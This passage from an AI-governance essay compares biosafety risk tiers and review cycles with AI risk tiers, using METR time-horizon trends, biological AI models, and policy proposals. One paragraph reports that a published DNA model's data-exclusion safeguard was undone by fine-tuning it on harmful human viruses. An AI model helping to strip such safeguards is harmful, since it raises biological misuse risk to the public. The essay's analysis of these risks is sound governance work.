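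Biosafety and AI differ most in how well mistakes discovered late can be corrected. A university can stop an experiment and destroy the virus, and a developer can add filters to a model that it runs itself. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and Chan and colleagues conclude that safeguards relying on the developer's control can no longer be enforced.

Evo 2's developers tried to build a safeguard into the model, which is trained on DNA, by leaving out the genomes of viruses known to infect people. Another team then trained the published model further on 110 harmful human viruses, and it gained a modest ability to pick out COVID variants that evade immunity. This strengthens the case for starting with a high tier when the evidence is unclear, as WHO did with the COVID virus, but the high tier has to come before publication. The closest parallel in biology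 is a published method such as the horsepox paper, which nobody could usefully reclassify after it came out.

### How quickly a tier goes out of date

Many American universities approve a biosafety protocol for three years. This works well enough because the stored virus usually changes little in that time, and the investigator has to report changes to the experiment.

AI moves faster. The evaluation group METR tracks a model's "time horizon," the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on November 20 that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues:

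growth = 2^(months between reviews / 3.6)

| Time between reviews | Where a gap of this length occurs | Growth in task length | Growth if the doubling time is 10% longer or shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Shortest planned gap between Anthropic's Risk Reports | 1.8 times | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| 6 months | Longest planned gap between those reports | 3.2 times | 2.9 to 3.6 times |
| 1 year | Longest gap between reviews of a risk plan under the July 2026 policy | 10 times | 8 to 13 times |
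| 3 years | Common length of a university's biosafety approval | 1,024 times | 550 to 2,200 times |
| 4 years | Longest gap between reviews of the July 2026 policy itself | 10,000 times | 4,500 to 29,000 times |

Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026. Ten more doublings would bring that to about 27,600 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. The trend could easily change speed over three years, so that number is too uncertain to plan around. Still, a safeguard chosen for today's models could be applied to very different ones before a three-year approval expired.

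The 10% margin in the table comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about four months of progress (3.6 × log₂ 2.3 ≈ 4.3), so a rule that took effect at a particular horizon might start four months early or late.

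A thousandfold increase in task length also isn't a thousandfold increase in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Progress on software is also little direct evidence of whether a novice with a chatbot could grow a virus.

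Most of this growth comes from new models. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve by itself, so its tier can remain correct until someone gives it better tools. The thresholds, tests and safeguards that a company applies to each new model go out of date much sooner.

When review dates are fixed, the amount of change between reviews depends on the pace of progress. At the current pace, task length triples in six months. If the doubling time fell to 2.4 months, task length would grow almost sixfold in the same period, without anyone having decided to accept more risk. To review after every doubling, a reviewer would have to return every 3.6 months now, and more often if progress sped up.

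Under the U.S. Government's July 2026 policy on biological research, a university panel must check each approved project's risk plan at least once a year, and the investigator must halt the work if the research or its context changes in a way that increases the risk. The AI equivalent would be a new review whenever a developer finishes a model, connects it to powerful tools or sees an unexpected jump in test scores. Scheduled reviews would still be useful in case the developer failed to notice a change or chose not to report it.

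### Biological AI models

The two systems overlap in AI models built for biology. Many of these models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and they can predict what a mutation will do or design a sequence that doesn't exist in nature. Chan and colleagues describe how scientists used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses. No published study has gone from an AI design to a tested new human pathogen.

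The July 2026 policy's ban does not cover purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. But if a team proposes to build an organism designed by software, the policy's tests for dangerous gain-of-function research apply just as they would if a person had designed it.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is supposed to convene a group from several agencies to monitor AI in biology. The policy gives the group no other task, no tiers to assign, no power to stop a project and no deadline for its first meeting. Nextgov nevertheless described it as an oversight body that will review how people develop and use the technology.

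Dividing the work this way makes sense if a digital design can do no harm until someone builds it, and if reviewers see the proposal before that happens. But a model or design that anyone can download may reach people the federal rules don't cover. The company that sells them DNA might then be the only one to check what they are making. In June 2026, according to Nextgov, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives and scientists signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and keep records.

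The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* describes a "streetlight effect," in which each part of the US system acts only on dangers that its existing tools can address. Computational research is treated this way. Universities and funders are used to reviewing laboratory proposals, and the policy applies its gain-of-function tests to a computer-generated design only when someone proposes to build it.

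Biosafety committees may also get busier. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* expects AI to increase the volume and speed of biological work and to let more people attempt ambitious experiments. Many committees have no full-time staff, so even harmless AI-designed projects could slow their reviews. The paper also argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents.

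### Who has assigned tiers to biological AI?

Chan and colleagues published a set of tiers in September 2026. The tiers rank a model's capabilities, so one model could have capabilities in several tiers.

| Tier | Abilities |
|---|---|
| High | Designing gene edits; rewriting a gene's sequence while keeping its function; changing what a protein does; running automated experiments |
| Moderate to high | Predicting which designs or organisms are dangerous |
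| Moderate | Designing protein structures; designing genetic circuits; screening possible drugs |
| Low | Analyzing data; screening libraries of molecules |

The three researchers assigned the tiers by judgment, after considering how useful an ability is for misuse, how easily people can get it, and how bad the consequences could be. They call the tiers a heuristic and warn against treating them as a validated scoring system. The tiers also depend on circumstances, so protein design is a moderate risk on its own but a more serious one if the user can order DNA or let a robot run the experiments. A reviewer would therefore have to know something about the user, and AI developers, unlike biosafety committees, often don't.

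According to Chan and colleagues, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in 2025, found 1,107 tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it, so developers apparently weren't restricting access to the riskier tools any more than to the others.

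This part of AI has many tools in many countries, so it resembles American biosafety more than it does the market for the largest models. An auditor can't examine all the developers, and some of them may not know that anyone expects a review. The history of biosafety projects that never reached a committee is therefore directly relevant.

Another proposal, Biosecurity Data Levels, would rank training data by how much it could add to a model's danger and set tighter controls at higher levels. The levels are hypotheses that still need testing. For general-purpose models, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has described a biosafety threshold at which a developer should consider further tests or stronger safeguards. It based the threshold on discussions among experts from its member companies and the wider biosafety community.

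Nobody appears to have published a test of whether separate reviewers would assign the same tiers under any of these schemes. Chan and colleagues don't report one for theirs. An easy first test would be to give a dozen specialists the ten abilities in the table, without the tiers, and ask each to rank them independently. If their answers varied as widely as those of the experts who judged the four student projects, a regulator would know not to attach legal duties to the tiers yet.

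### Scholars who defend or reject the comparison

People were recommending that AI researchers learn from biosafety well before Anthropic borrowed its safety levels. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), about software that can fake images and audio, listed practices worth studying, including safety officers, training, and organizations that define safety levels. It also cautioned that a field can have a practice without using it consistently or benefiting from it. The biosafety committees that had no minutes to show Hammond are an example.

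*Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the central idea of matching protection to risk. Part of its argument is that companies spend far more on making AI capable than on making it safe, so they should direct the safety spending to the models that need it most. This is a good reason to have tiers, but it doesn't show that anyone can assign them reliably.

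In *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) studied the select agent program, which controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens. They chose it because in both biosafety and AI, governments have too few experts, risks are hard to forecast, and some harm could occur before a product is released. IAPS, the think tank that published the study, presents the program as a precedent for licensing AI during development. Such licensing would address the theft of a model before release, which a tier assigned to the finished model would come too late to prevent.

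The study also criticizes the program's reliance on checklists and favors rules based on risk. The government has since made that switch in its gain-of-function policy, which left the policy's boundaries vaguer. Under licensing, someone would still have to judge which AI projects were dangerous enough to need a license.

David Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk*, thinks the differences matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which have evolved some defenses and which scientists have long studied. AI could do harm through computers, courts, infrastructure or the economy, few of which were designed to withstand it. This is a strong objection to a single scale of AI risk tiers. Biosafety risk groups can run from 1 to 4 because they all measure disease, whereas an AI model could be harmless in biology and dangerous in cybersecurity. The leading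 developers have partly accepted this point by setting separate thresholds for separate dangers.

Manheim also wrote that biology had reporting standards and known authorities to receive reports, while AI had neither. That was a fair description in May 2024, but California and the EU now require developers to report serious incidents to public bodies. His third argument is still sound. Biologists tend to support safety rules because the rules protect them personally, and AI researchers have less of that incentive. Manheim doesn't reject every borrowed practice, but he wants each field's safety systems to suit its own risks, and he accepts comparison as a way to think about their design.

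*AI Biorisk*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, objects to mandatory regulation of AI models in general. It argues that software is a form of knowledge and that governments can't easily stop knowledge from spreading. A law aimed only at the leading companies doesn't avoid the problem, because other developers soon match what those companies can do today. The argument is strongest for small biological models, which a university group may be able to train and publish. It is weaker for the largest models, whose developers need enormous computing facilities that a regulator can find. Even a year's delay would have some value if governments used it to improve their defenses.

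*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, includes controls on AI models and DNA orders, but most of its main chapters cover detecting an outbreak, tracing who caused it, responding and recovering. These measures work regardless of which tier a reviewer chose. Chan and colleagues similarly want to spread responsibility among developers, cloud companies, DNA suppliers, laboratories and regulators, so that one wrong rating wouldn't remove all the protection.

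China has applied the committee model directly to AI. According to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), its 2026 AI ethics rules require institutional ethics committees and tiered review, much as its 2023 rules do for science and technology generally. If Chinese institutions publish their committees' decisions, researchers could compare how different committees rate similar AI projects, which would be more direct evidence than any from biology laboratories.
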